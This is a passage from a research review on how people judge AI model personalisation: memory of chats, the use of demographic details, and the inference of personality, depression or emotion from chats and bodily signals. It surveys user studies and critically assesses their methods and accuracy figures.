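| Access to their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Only chat history scored above the midpoint, and its score is close to the one in PRISM-X. On this evidence, companies shouldn't assume that people who accept a chatbot remembering their chats will also accept it connecting to their inbox. The chatbot was already a party to the chats but not to the emails.

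In the same survey, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private.

#### What the scenarios found

Participants rated the appropriateness of scenarios in which conversations were shared with outside organisations, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the reference scenario, a hospital received the conversations to improve people's experience with AI, after asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details. Despite these favourable terms, the scenario scored only 41.4.

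Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the score by 4.2 points, leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Telling people about the collection without asking for consent did not detectably change the score compared with asking first, which suggests that participants mainly objected to secrecy.

These effects are small, adding up to less than 8 points. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect, although contextual integrity would predict one for both. The margins of error are about 2 points, so a large difference between a hospital and an insurer is unlikely. The theory can accommodate this if people mainly object to their chats leaving the service at all. The result for the recipient's country is less certain because, for appropriateness, the published table repeats figures from the recipient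 rows in the country rows. The ratings of concern don't have this error and also showed no effect of country.

### Which kinds of data worry people

Chat history can contain almost anything, so how acceptable people find its use should depend on what they have talked about. In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) asked 422 people in Britain, South Africa, the rest of Europe and elsewhere how worried they would be if a chatbot service had access to each of 20 types of data. The sample included 138 people who used only online services such as ChatGPT, 163 who ran a model on their own computer, most of whom also used online services, and 121 who didn't use chatbots.

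This table gives the share who were at least moderately worried, for eight of the 20 types.

| Type of data | Online-only users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Location and movements | 75% | 86% |
| Wealth | 74% | 86% |
| Mental health | 50% | 73% |
| Physical health | 49% | 74% |
| Job and education | 36% | 47% |
| Political views | 35% | 38% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 33% | 55% |
| Religion | 19% | 27% |

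The GDPR gives special protection to data about religion and politics, which worried relatively few people, but not to data about wealth or location, which worried most people. A memory system that left out only the specially protected topics would still keep some of the information people worry about most.

Non-users worried more than users, especially about health and lifestyle. Almost all PRISM-X participants had used language models, so the general public might find memory less acceptable than they did. However, non-users rarely gave worry as their reason for not using chatbots. Of those who gave a reason, 65 per cent said they had no need or opportunity to use one, and 10 per cent mentioned a lack of trust.

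People's comfort also depends on how detailed the data is. About 38 per cent of online-only users would be very or extremely comfortable sharing their position on the political spectrum, but only 20 per cent would be as comfortable sharing a list of their votes. Similarly, an assistant that needs only a rough location to suggest a day trip could store "lives in northern England" instead of an address.

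Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 British users what they would tell a chatbot if the information were relevant to their task. Only 6 per cent were completely unwilling to share their personality and interests, compared with 21 per cent for health and 93 per cent for banking details. Telling an assistant that you are shy, to get better advice about a party, is different from letting it work out your personality and keep the result, so this finding need not conflict with the low PRISM-X score for psychological characteristics.

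### Why useful memory can feel out of control

Memory saves people from repeating themselves, which explains much of its appeal. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews in which people weighed this convenience against their privacy and asked for finer control over what ChatGPT kept. People may want the convenience but not feel that they decide what the assistant learns, which would explain the low autonomy score for chat history in PRISM-X.

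Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some had found out only later that the assistant had kept the information. Others had deleted it but doubted that it was "truly gone". People couldn't always withhold the information, because they needed to describe a relationship or a symptom to get help with it. A few had said more than they intended while upset, drunk or short of sleep.

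The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. These included health and money, but also negative feelings about oneself and tensions with friends or colleagues, which few privacy laws mention. Context also mattered within a category. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

People can't always find or understand the controls they are given. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a mock assistant with an ordinary memory page and asked them to deal with information they wouldn't want it to keep. Three found the page, while seven asked the assistant to forget the information and two deleted the conversation. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 36 per cent wrongly thought that opting out of model training would also erase what the model had already learned from their chats.

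### Controls that researchers have tried

The same 15 people also tried Fence, a system Xu and colleagues designed to act before anything enters memory. Users choose in advance which of the 15 categories to protect, and all are on by default. If a message falls into a protected category, the assistant still answers it, but Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory. A banner names the category and lets the user override the decision.

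Twelve of the 15 participants understood the assistant's memory better with Fence than with the ordinary page, and ten trusted Fence more. Both differences were statistically significant. Mental effort didn't fall significantly, because participants had to think about their settings. One participant liked that Fence acted "before it even gets to the memory", which removed the doubt about whether deletion had worked.

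The evidence is still limited, because participants tried a prototype for only about an hour and the researchers had recruited people who had previously wanted an AI not to keep something. In a test on 1,300 messages, the model Fence used for automatic detection missed 18 per cent of the category labels that human judges had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. False alarms can remove useful material when they exclude an entire conversation. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat might contain months of such material, and that a fictional character's trauma isn't a secret about the author.

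Making memory visible may help by itself. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated a chatbot less favourably when its memory was hidden, but more favourably when they could see what it remembered. Involving the user at risky moments may also help. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Full personalisation made people more worried and less trusting, partly because they felt less in control. These effects were weaker when the agent's freedom to act depended on the risk, but not when it had complete freedom.

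A different approach is to change the message before sending it. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 prompts, the researchers judged that about nine in ten rewritten versions still got a useful answer. This would suit a factual question better than a request for sympathy, where the personal details matter more.

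People also want different kinds of control over memory. Drawing on interviews about AI companions, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) distinguishes control over what a system stores from permission to bring it up. One user described a role-play character that repeated a familiar gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket, without mentioning that it had happened before. Users can't tell from a list of stored facts whether an assistant will use them this tactfully.

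*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews about disclosing a disability to AI assistants. The interviewer suggested a memory switch on each message, separate personas with their own memories, and memories that expire. Six participants discussed keeping contexts separate. One cared only about who could get into their account, and another, who learned during the interview that assistants have memory, found the options helpful. A third said that more control would help only "if AI were not so ableist". Better memory settings can't reassure someone who expects the assistant to misuse the information when answering them.

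## Demographic information and the tasks it is used for

Chats often reveal a user's age, gender, ethnicity or education, so an assistant may have these details even if the user never entered them in a profile. PRISM-X participants gave demographics an average acceptability rating of 60.7, but they rated the source in general, not for a particular request. When other researchers asked Americans about 60 specific requests, the share who wanted a personalised answer ranged from 21 to 66 per cent.

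### How the details reach an assistant

Users can state their demographic details themselves. In spring 2025, ChatGPT's settings had boxes for a name, an occupation and anything else the user wanted it to know. An assistant's memory can store the same information in short notes. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested notes such as "User name is Tyrone" and "User is a Black male". Models can also infer demographic details from a person's dialect or choice of topics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews research in which models inferred users' race, gender, age or income and gave answers that reflected stereotypes.

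Demographic details can affect the advice that models give about pay and health. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) put 1,666 questions to seven models and conveyed the same demographic details in six ways. When the text stated the user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and were over 10 percentage points more likely to tell them to seek medical attention. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on demographics.

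Extra details about the user can also make answers worse. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on a test of understanding emotions, and nearly all 11 scored lower. This fits the weak result for demographic prompts in PRISM-X.

### Which requests people want personalised

For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025, with 300 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 requests drawn at random from a list of 60 and ticked those for which they would want automatic personalisation.

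"What should I make for dinner tonight?" ranked highest, at 66 per cent, followed by a question about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63 per cent) and one about holidays for solo travellers (62 per cent). Two questions about Python code ranked lowest, at 21 per cent each. The table gives averages by domain.

| Domain | Share wanting personalisation |
|---|---|
| Travel | 56.5% |
| Employment | 52.6% |
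| Presentation | 50.8% |
| Relationships | 49.4% |
| Business and marketing | 45.8% |
| Entertainment | 43.9% |
| Health | 41.1% |
| Art | 39.6% |
| Education | 33.5% |
| Legal | 31.1% |
| Technology | 29.7% |

People wanted personalisation more for subjective requests (48 per cent) than for objective ones (34 per cent). That makes sense, since what counts as a good holiday varies from person to person, unlike the value of a factorial. But support could differ widely between requests on similar subjects. For example, 57 per cent wanted personalised suggestions of therapy approaches for anxiety, but only 31 per cent wanted a personalised list of the symptoms of high blood pressure.

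Only 23 per cent wanted personalisation when asking how to apply for a green card, although the procedure depends on the applicant's circumstances. Some may have assumed there was one official answer, and others may not have wanted an assistant to use what it knew about their immigration status.

The wording probably affected these figures. Wang and colleagues told participants that wanting personalisation meant wanting an answer "different from what others might receive". Someone who wanted a clear explanation at their own level might not have thought of that as wanting a different answer. An empty box counted as a no, so participants who skipped requests lowered the percentages. Since half the participants were Black, the overall figures don't describe Americans in general.

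Participants also wrote their own rules for when a chatbot should personalise. The most common theme was to leave out work (22 per cent), and the most popular topic for personalisation was food (18 per cent). But the survey page gave two sample rules, one about food and one about leaving out work, so many people may have adapted them. Only 14 of the 1,200 mentioned demographics.

### Who wants race or gender taken into account

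For each request they had ticked, participants chose which characteristics the assistant should consider: race, gender, age, others such as occupation or communication preferences, or something else. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues' *Personalization Double Binds*, a later version of the paper, gives the results by group, along with how worried participants were, from 0 to 10, about answers based on stereotypes and answers that were too generic. In the table, the stereotype ratings refer to racial stereotypes for the first two groups and gender stereotypes for the other two.

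| Group | Requests they wanted personalised by race or gender | Worry about stereotypes | Worry about generic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 16.7% (race) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| White participants | 11.1% (race) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Women | 23.0% (gender) | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Men | 19.9% (gender) | 3.6 | 5.3 |

Participants wanted some kind of personalisation for about 42 per cent of requests. Race mattered to them in roughly a third of those cases and gender in roughly half. These shares may be high, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to write questions that might call for personalisation by race or gender.

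Black participants most often wanted an AI assistant to consider their race for a poem about identity and belonging (36 per cent), and White participants for a haircut (27 per cent). Women most often wanted it to consider their gender for a wedding outfit (56 per cent), and men for advice on what to look for in a partner (44 per cent).

The question about generic answers was leading. It began with a statement that internet users tend to be "educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or White" and that default answers might suit this "mainstream user". This could have worried Black participants more than White ones. The statement didn't mention gender, and the gap between women and men was only 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 between Black and White participants. The larger gaps in worry about stereotypes can't come from this statement, because participants answered the question about stereotypes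 first.

#### The chatbot's apparent race

Participants saw one of three versions of the chatbot: Kate, with the face of a White woman; Imani, with the face of a Black woman; or a version without a face. They wanted personalisation for 43.5 per cent of requests with Kate and 40.6 per cent with Imani, and the figure for the faceless version was in between. Black and White participants both wanted more race-based personalisation when the chatbot's face was of the other race than when it was of their own.

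Wang and colleagues suggest that people took the face as a sign of whom the system was built for. A Black user who thinks a chatbot was designed for White people might want it to take race into account to correct for that. This is plausible, but the study used only one face and one name for each race, so people may have reacted to something else about Kate or Imani. The 2.9-point difference is also less certain than it looks. The published margin of 1.1 points around each average matches a calculation that treats all 8,000 answers about a chatbot as independent, but each participant gave 20 of them.

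### The double bind

Wang and colleagues argue that personalisation puts Black people and women in a double bind. They take the idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who describes choices in which every option makes people contribute to their own oppression. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without personalisation, an assistant writes for a default user, often a young, educated White man, so its answers suit Black people and women less well.
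2. With personalisation, it may use their race or gender and give them stereotyped answers.
3. They have to accept one or the other.
4. Therefore they lose whichever they choose.

The researchers describe the harm from generic answers as indirect discrimination, because everyone gets the same treatment but it serves some people worse. Stereotyped answers would be direct discrimination, because the assistant would treat people differently based on their group.

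There is some evidence that default answers are narrow. When 400 people asked ChatGPT for five cuisines to cook, 387 got a usable answer. It suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of them, and Ethiopian to only four. But nobody measured whether Black participants were less satisfied with their lists than White participants, so the lack of variety could have disappointed everyone equally.

The evidence that assistants give stereotyped answers is even weaker. In the comparisons below, ChatGPT and Gemini mostly gave similar suggestions to Black and White users, and to women and men. People who haven't been stereotyped by an assistant may still reasonably fear it, particularly if they have been stereotyped elsewhere, but their fear doesn't show that assistants are doing it.

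The claim that users must accept one harm or the other is the easiest to dispute, because users can state their preferences directly. Someone who wants West African recipes can say so in their instructions, and the assistant then doesn't need to know their race. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of friendly and direct chatbots, similarly advises designers to let users choose a style instead of inferring one from demographics. It found no significant difference between women and men in how the two styles affected them.

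Wang and colleagues reply that individual controls are not enough, because many people can't say clearly when they want personalisation. One participant's rule was "Personalize where a unique response is required", which gives a model little guidance. Relying on controls may also be unfair. If White users get suitable answers by default and Black users have to write instructions first, the instructions reduce the harm but leave Black users with extra work. The researchers propose making default answers less Western, so that majority users would share the inconvenience. For dinner ideas, this might just mean listing Ethiopian food more often.

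The four groups hardly differed in what they said they would do. In every group, more than half said they would switch on each type of personalisation offered, including personalisation from chat history. This could mean that the dilemma isn't severe enough to affect decisions, but Wang and colleagues think people can make the same choice while feeling very differently about it. Black participants and women did report more of both worries, which supports the point about feelings, but the survey doesn't establish that assistants cause both harms.

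### What ChatGPT and Gemini gave people

For a second study, the researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, again in four equal groups. Participants switched personalisation on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions resembled requests from the survey, and each asked for five suggestions, such as films, haircuts or dating apps.

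To measure personalisation, the researchers calculated how many suggestions fell outside the five most common ones:

V = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

Here p₁ is the share of users who received the most common suggestion, p₂ the share who received the second most common, and so on. If everyone gets the same five films, V is 0. If the five most common films go to 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent of users, their average is 60 per cent, so V is 40 per cent.

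The researchers compared V with the share of survey participants who had wanted personalisation. V was usually higher, which they interpret as more personalisation than people want, but it was lower for cuisines and dating apps.

V and the survey figure are not directly comparable, because V is a share of suggestions and the survey figure is a share of people. They would match if everyone who wanted personalisation got five unusual suggestions and everyone else got the standard five. Suppose 56 per cent of people want personalised film suggestions, and the assistant replaces three of the five standard films for each of them. Everyone gets what they asked for, but V is only 34 per cent, which would look like too little personalisation. The finding for cuisines is still fairly reliable, because nearly everyone on ChatGPT received the same two, while 66 per cent of survey participants wanted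 personalised dinner ideas.

#### Variety or personalisation

V can also overstate personalisation, because it counts all variety as personalisation. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same person can get different answers to the same question. If an assistant picks five films at random from a list of ten, each film goes to about half the users, so V is about 50 per cent even though the assistant knows nothing about the users. V is also 50 per cent if an assistant gives five films to all women and five different films to all men.

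Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, provide a partial check. They compared answers from real users' accounts with answers to the same questions sent repeatedly to the same models through an API, a software connection that carries no information about the user. Answers from real accounts varied more on all nine questions that asked for recommendations. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API but only 35 per cent in real accounts. Randomness in the model alone therefore doesn't explain the variety.

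Even so, the extra variety may not come from personal information. ChatGPT and Gemini add instructions and features to the underlying models, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that a model behaves the same way in a chatbot as it does through an API. Some participants also mistakenly asked the question after an earlier conversation instead of in a new chat. This happened in 4 of the 32 usable links that the researchers checked.

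Varied suggestions are not necessarily personalised, as ChatGPT's answers about dating apps show. When queried through the API, GPT-4o mini, the model behind the ChatGPT answers, never suggested apps aimed at queer people. In real accounts, ChatGPT suggested Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Of the 77 queer participants on ChatGPT, 14 (18 per cent) received a suggestion for any queer app, so at least 46 of the 60 Grindr suggestions went to the other 323 participants (14 per cent of them). ChatGPT was barely more likely to suggest these apps to queer participants than to the others.

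Restaurant recommendations were more clearly personalised. When answers that listed only chains are excluded, participants confirmed that 59 per cent of ChatGPT's recommendations and 81 per cent of Gemini's were local. But this shows that the assistants used people's location, not their race or gender.

Wang and colleagues compared how often each suggestion went to women and to men, then shuffled the gender labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. They did the same for race. Most of the 22 planned comparisons showed no significant difference. Both assistants suggested different haircuts to women and men, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Women tended to get cards with slightly lower fees and neighbourhoods with slightly lower incomes. American law restricts discrimination in advertisements for housing and credit, but it is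 unclear how the rules apply to a chatbot's suggestions.

These tests can detect only differences between large groups. An assistant could personalise answers well for each individual without producing any average difference between women and men. To test for individual personalisation, researchers could have each participant ask the same question twice, each time in a new chat. If two lists from one account overlapped no more than lists from different accounts, the differences between lists would be random.

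*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) makes a similar comparison with invented users. It measures the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five that share three brands score 3/7, or 0.43. Repeating the same prompt gave overlaps of 0.50 to 0.61, while prompts from different invented users gave 0.22 to 0.35. The descriptions of the users therefore changed the recommendations more than chance alone would.

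### Why invented profiles exaggerate

Most research on demographic bias in assistants uses invented users, because real accounts are hard to study. More than half the people who started one field study dropped out, many because they didn't want to log in or create an account. But results from invented users can be very different from results from real ones.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by adding "Keep in mind that I am", followed by a race or gender, to the request for films. GPT-4o mini then recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98 per cent of men and no women. It recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and to 6 per cent of White users. In the real ChatGPT accounts, half of which belonged to Black participants, *Black Panther* was recommended once in 400.

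One reason is that "keep in mind" is an instruction. A model that reads it just before a request for films has grounds to think that the user wants the information to affect the answer. A note stored months ago, or a name in a settings page, carries no such suggestion. Weeber and colleagues measured how much the route matters, using 24 combinations of a task and a demographic characteristic:

| How the model received the information | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
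|---|---|
| Stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Implied by real past conversations | 9 of 24 |
| Implied by a name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

The past conversations came from the original PRISM study. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group and didn't match their topics, so some of those nine differences may be due to what people had talked about.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that the way a user's race was signalled affected a model's answers more than which race it was. They took 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice and recorded how each answer changed when they added a sign of the user's race. When they used the same kind of sign, such as a name, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. When they signalled the same race in different ways, the correlation was only 0.66.

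Real accounts also differ from invented users in how much information they hold. An invented user is often described only by a demographic label, so the model has little other information to use. About 40 per cent of the ChatGPT users in the field study had no saved memories, while others had long histories in which their job, hobbies and last ten questions could influence the response alongside clues about their gender.

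Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that models made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only implied it. The paper lists its artificial prompts as a limitation, but the result is a reason not to assume that unstated information is safe.

Invented profiles are still useful for showing what a model would do if an account contained an explicit label. Such labels may be more common now than in spring 2025, when the field study used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because memory systems have since begun to compile summaries from many chats. A summary containing "Black woman, 34, teacher" makes an account more like an invented profile. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with and without such information. Adding it raised the average score for bringing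 irrelevant personal details into answers by 36 per cent, while retrieving more or fewer memories made almost no difference.

### What a single score for demographics conceals

PRISM-X participants used sliders that covered all demographic details and all tasks together. A rating of 60 could come from someone who would like an assistant to consider her age when suggesting a wedding outfit but not her gender when suggesting a credit card, or from someone with no strong feelings about either. A company that took the average of 60.7 as mild approval could lose the first person's trust by using her gender just once to suggest a credit card.

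As with psychological characteristics, the score does not reflect how the assistant got the information or what it did with it. People who approve of using demographics may be hoping for Ethiopian recipes but get a film recommendation based on race.

A vignette experiment could vary the task, the personal detail and how the assistant learned that detail. One vignette might read, "The assistant works out your gender from your chats and uses it to suggest credit cards." The experiment could also show participants two sample answers, one with the detail and one without, and ask whether the personalised answer was better, which neither PRISM-X nor the survey of 60 requests asked.

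## Psychological characteristics and physiological signals

PRISM-X participants found psychological characteristics and physiological signals the least acceptable sources, with average ratings of 49.7 and 35.8 respectively. An assistant can use someone's age directly, but it has to interpret a facial expression or a run of gloomy messages. Software often gets such interpretations wrong, which may be part of the reason for the lower ratings. But people mind some bodily measurements much less than others, and many will tell a chatbot about symptoms of depression when they know what the information is for.

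### How an assistant could obtain the data

The simplest way to learn about someone's mood or personality is to ask. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and measure them with questionnaires. The PHQ-9 is a common questionnaire for depression. It has nine questions about symptoms such as fatigue and feelings of worthlessness. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

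A chatbot can ask the questions in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China completed it both on their own and with a voice-based chatbot. The two total scores were identical for 45 per cent of participants, and overall agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

The alternative is to infer the answers from ordinary messages. Researchers collect chats from people who have also filled in a questionnaire, then train a model to predict their scores from their words. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, with 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. Those who scored 10 or more used words like "I" and "me" 30.8 times per 1,000 words, compared with 25.3 for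 the others. They also had more of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2 per cent against 9.7). Neither pattern is strong evidence on its own, since a person may work nights or be writing about their own life, but a model can combine many such clues.

The University of Michigan's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) lists vocal tone, facial expressions and data from wearable devices among the inputs to emotion AI, the commercial name for software that infers how people feel. A laptop's microphone and camera could supply the first two, and a wristband could supply heart rate. Even accurate measurements need interpretation, because someone with a pulse of 110 could be frightened, excited or climbing the stairs.

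### How accurate the inferences are

#### Personality

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained models to predict personality traits from 62,090 real chats by 668 ChatGPT users. For each trait, the models chose among three categories, so random guesses would be right a third of the time if the categories were equally common. The best accuracy was 61 per cent (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*). Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest to predict, and longer chat histories improved accuracy.

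Accuracy also varied with the topic of the chats. When people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves, accuracy for extraversion was 44 per cent higher than the baseline. This is a relative gain, so a baseline of 33 per cent would rise to about 48 per cent, and more than half the guesses would still be wrong.

Models without special training did worse on transcripts of interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models interviews in which 555 Americans talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation between a model's estimate of a trait and the person's own questionnaire was 0.25, so the estimates accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the differences between people. Yet the estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the test, so a developer who checks only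 whether a system gives consistent answers could greatly overestimate its accuracy.

The models in that study were small or are now old, and newer ones may do better. A chatbot can also ask follow-up questions, unlike a model reading a transcript. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot instructed to draw out relevant information reached an average correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about 20 per cent of the differences.

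#### Depression

Two studies from 2026 tried to identify people above the PHQ threshold, with very different results. Sehgal and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT histories. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used people's first week of conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Its researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and propose using the method to monitor symptoms without questionnaires.

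| | ChatGPT histories | Ash conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 766 | 3,953 (422 in the final test) |
| Share at or above the threshold | 25% | 82% |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Share of those people whom the model flagged | 49% | 92% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 34% | 91% |

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person above the threshold than to a randomly chosen person below it. Guessing gives 0.5. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their AUC of 0.59 is too weak for screening.

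The 91 per cent figure for Ash is less impressive than it looks, because flagging everyone in the test would have been right 80 per cent of the time. The model also wrongly flagged 36 per cent of people below the threshold. With the same error rates among the 766 ChatGPT users, it would correctly flag about 179 people and wrongly flag about 206, so more than half its flags would be wrong. It would probably do even worse in practice, because people open Ash to talk about how they feel, while mental health came up in only 3 to 6 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations.

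Differences in technique may also explain some of the gap. Tieleman and colleagues trained a language model with 27 billion weights, while the best model for the ChatGPT histories relied on counts of different kinds of words. A stronger model might infer more from ordinary chats.

For personalisation, mistakes about people with few symptoms matter as much as missed cases. Of the 29 people in the Ash test with minimal symptoms, the model placed only one in the right band and most of the others one band too high. An assistant using these estimates might speak gently and cautiously to someone who was cheerful. Some of the errors may come from the questionnaires, because a language model that reviewed the transcripts found statements contradicting the PHQ-9 total in 10 per cent of cases.

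#### Faces, voices and other signals

Noura Howell, who studies emotion AI at Georgia Tech, says it is prone to bias and has several shortfalls that can make its results inaccurate (Georgia Tech, 2025). Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, likewise cite research that found poor accuracy, demographic bias and limited scientific validity. Combining signals may help. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes systems that use text, audio and video together to estimate how severe a person's depression is, but calls for systematic validation before clinical use.

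Mixed emotions are one difficulty for systems that infer emotion from speech. In interviews for *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), 11 participants described emotions as mixtures, such as calm and sad, without being prompted. A system that has to choose one label for each sentence would miss part of such a mixture even if it analysed the voice perfectly.

Emotion AI is on the market despite these weaknesses. The University of Michigan article reports that over half of large American employers use it to infer employees' internal states, in industries including call centres, banking and nursing.

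### Headsets that sense the body

The study that comes closest to covering an assistant with bodily sensors is about extended reality, which includes virtual reality headsets and devices that add digital objects to the user's real surroundings. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany through Prolific. Participants were 31 years old on average, and nearly all had used generative AI. They read about a headset that users could talk to and saw a picture of it, but didn't try one.

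The researchers randomly varied whether the headset showed a virtual or a mixed world, whether it understood only set commands or used a language model, and whether it processed speech on the device, on the user's own server or in the provider's cloud. None of these made a detectable difference to acceptance or concern. On scales from 1 to 5, participants expected the headset to be fun (about 4.0) but were lukewarm about using one (2.8), and their concern about security and privacy averaged 3.7.

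Participants then ranked 12 types of data from most concerning (1) to least (12). Each type's average rank would be 6.5 if they had no shared opinion.

| Data | Average rank | Data | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 4.34 | Movements | 6.55 |
| Video | 4.50 | Text | 7.33 |
| Audio | 4.94 | Heart rate | 7.86 |
| Images | 5.35 | Reaction times | 7.94 |
| Eye tracking | 5.67 | State of virtual objects | 8.63 |
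| Brain waves | 5.84 | Body temperature | 9.05 |

Bodily data appear at both ends of this list. Eye tracking, one of the two examples PRISM-X gives of physiological signals, worried people more than text did, while heart rate and body temperature worried them less. This is a good reason not to apply the PRISM-X score for cameras to every kind of bodily signal.

A low rank doesn't show approval, however, because someone who objects to all 12 types of data still has to rank one of them last. Participants also disagreed about whether such a headset could detect heart rate, body temperature or brain waves, and people may worry less about data they think a device can't collect. These doubts can't fully explain the ranking, because they applied equally to brain waves and heart rate, yet brain waves ranked about two places higher. Comparing video is also difficult, because a headset's camera may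 film the user's home and family, whereas the camera in PRISM-X filmed the user's face.

### Reasons for the low ratings

PRISM-X participants didn't explain their answers, so the reasons have to come from the pattern of their scores and from other research.

#### Lack of control

Users cannot fully control what their messages reveal about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users stated details such as their age or gender. A language model could still infer their country and gender fairly well, mostly from the first 5 per cent of each history, though it made large errors for some groups and misclassified half the women as men. The study tested demographic details, but people may also reveal their mood and personality without mentioning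 them, and they have even less control over what their faces reveal.

Lack of control probably helps to explain why people prefer written instructions to all this. It is less useful for explaining why the two lowest-scoring sources did worse than chat history, which also leaves users unsure what they have revealed:

| Points below chat history | Usefulness | Autonomy | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
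| Psychological characteristics | 15.6 | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| Physiological signals | 29.8 | 24.4 | 30.2 |

If control were the main difference, the gap should be largest for autonomy, but it is smallest there.

#### Sensitivity

People can be comfortable discussing intimate matters with a chatbot. Participants in the HopeBot study, who had just answered questions about depression, rated their comfort at 8.4 out of 10, and 87 per cent were willing to use the chatbot again or recommend it. Of the 75 who compared it with the self-completed form, 71 per cent trusted the chatbot more.

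That is far above the PRISM-X comfort score of 47 out of 100 for psychological characteristics, but the two are hard to compare. The HopeBot participants had agreed to join a study of depression screening, and they rated a conversation they had just had rather than an imagined assistant that might use information about their mental health in every later answer. Still, their ratings suggest that sensitive content alone is not enough to make people uncomfortable.

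#### Doubts about accuracy

Interviewees in the study of speech emotion AI were sceptical of fully automated systems and wanted a person to check that the software had identified their emotions correctly. The University of Michigan article describes workers who fear that emotion AI will misread them as well as monitor them. The accuracy figures above suggest that these doubts are reasonable. The figures may also help explain the low usefulness scores, since an assistant that misjudges its user's mood can easily give worse answers than one that ignores it.

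#### The camera

The headset study is the best evidence for this explanation, because video and eye tracking ranked well above heart rate. But the measurements differed as well as the sensors, so the study can't separate their effects.

Purpose can also change how people feel about the same sensor. Bozkir and Kasneci cite earlier research in which people were comfortable with eye tracking for early detection of disease or hands-free control. The PRISM-X description gave no such purpose.

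### Emotion recognition at work and in healthcare

Much of the research on emotion AI concerns employers and hospitals, which have more power over people than a chatbot usually does. An employee who dislikes being monitored may not be able to refuse, and a mistaken reading of their emotions could damage their career. Low acceptability ratings in these settings are therefore weak evidence of how people would rate assistants they choose to use.

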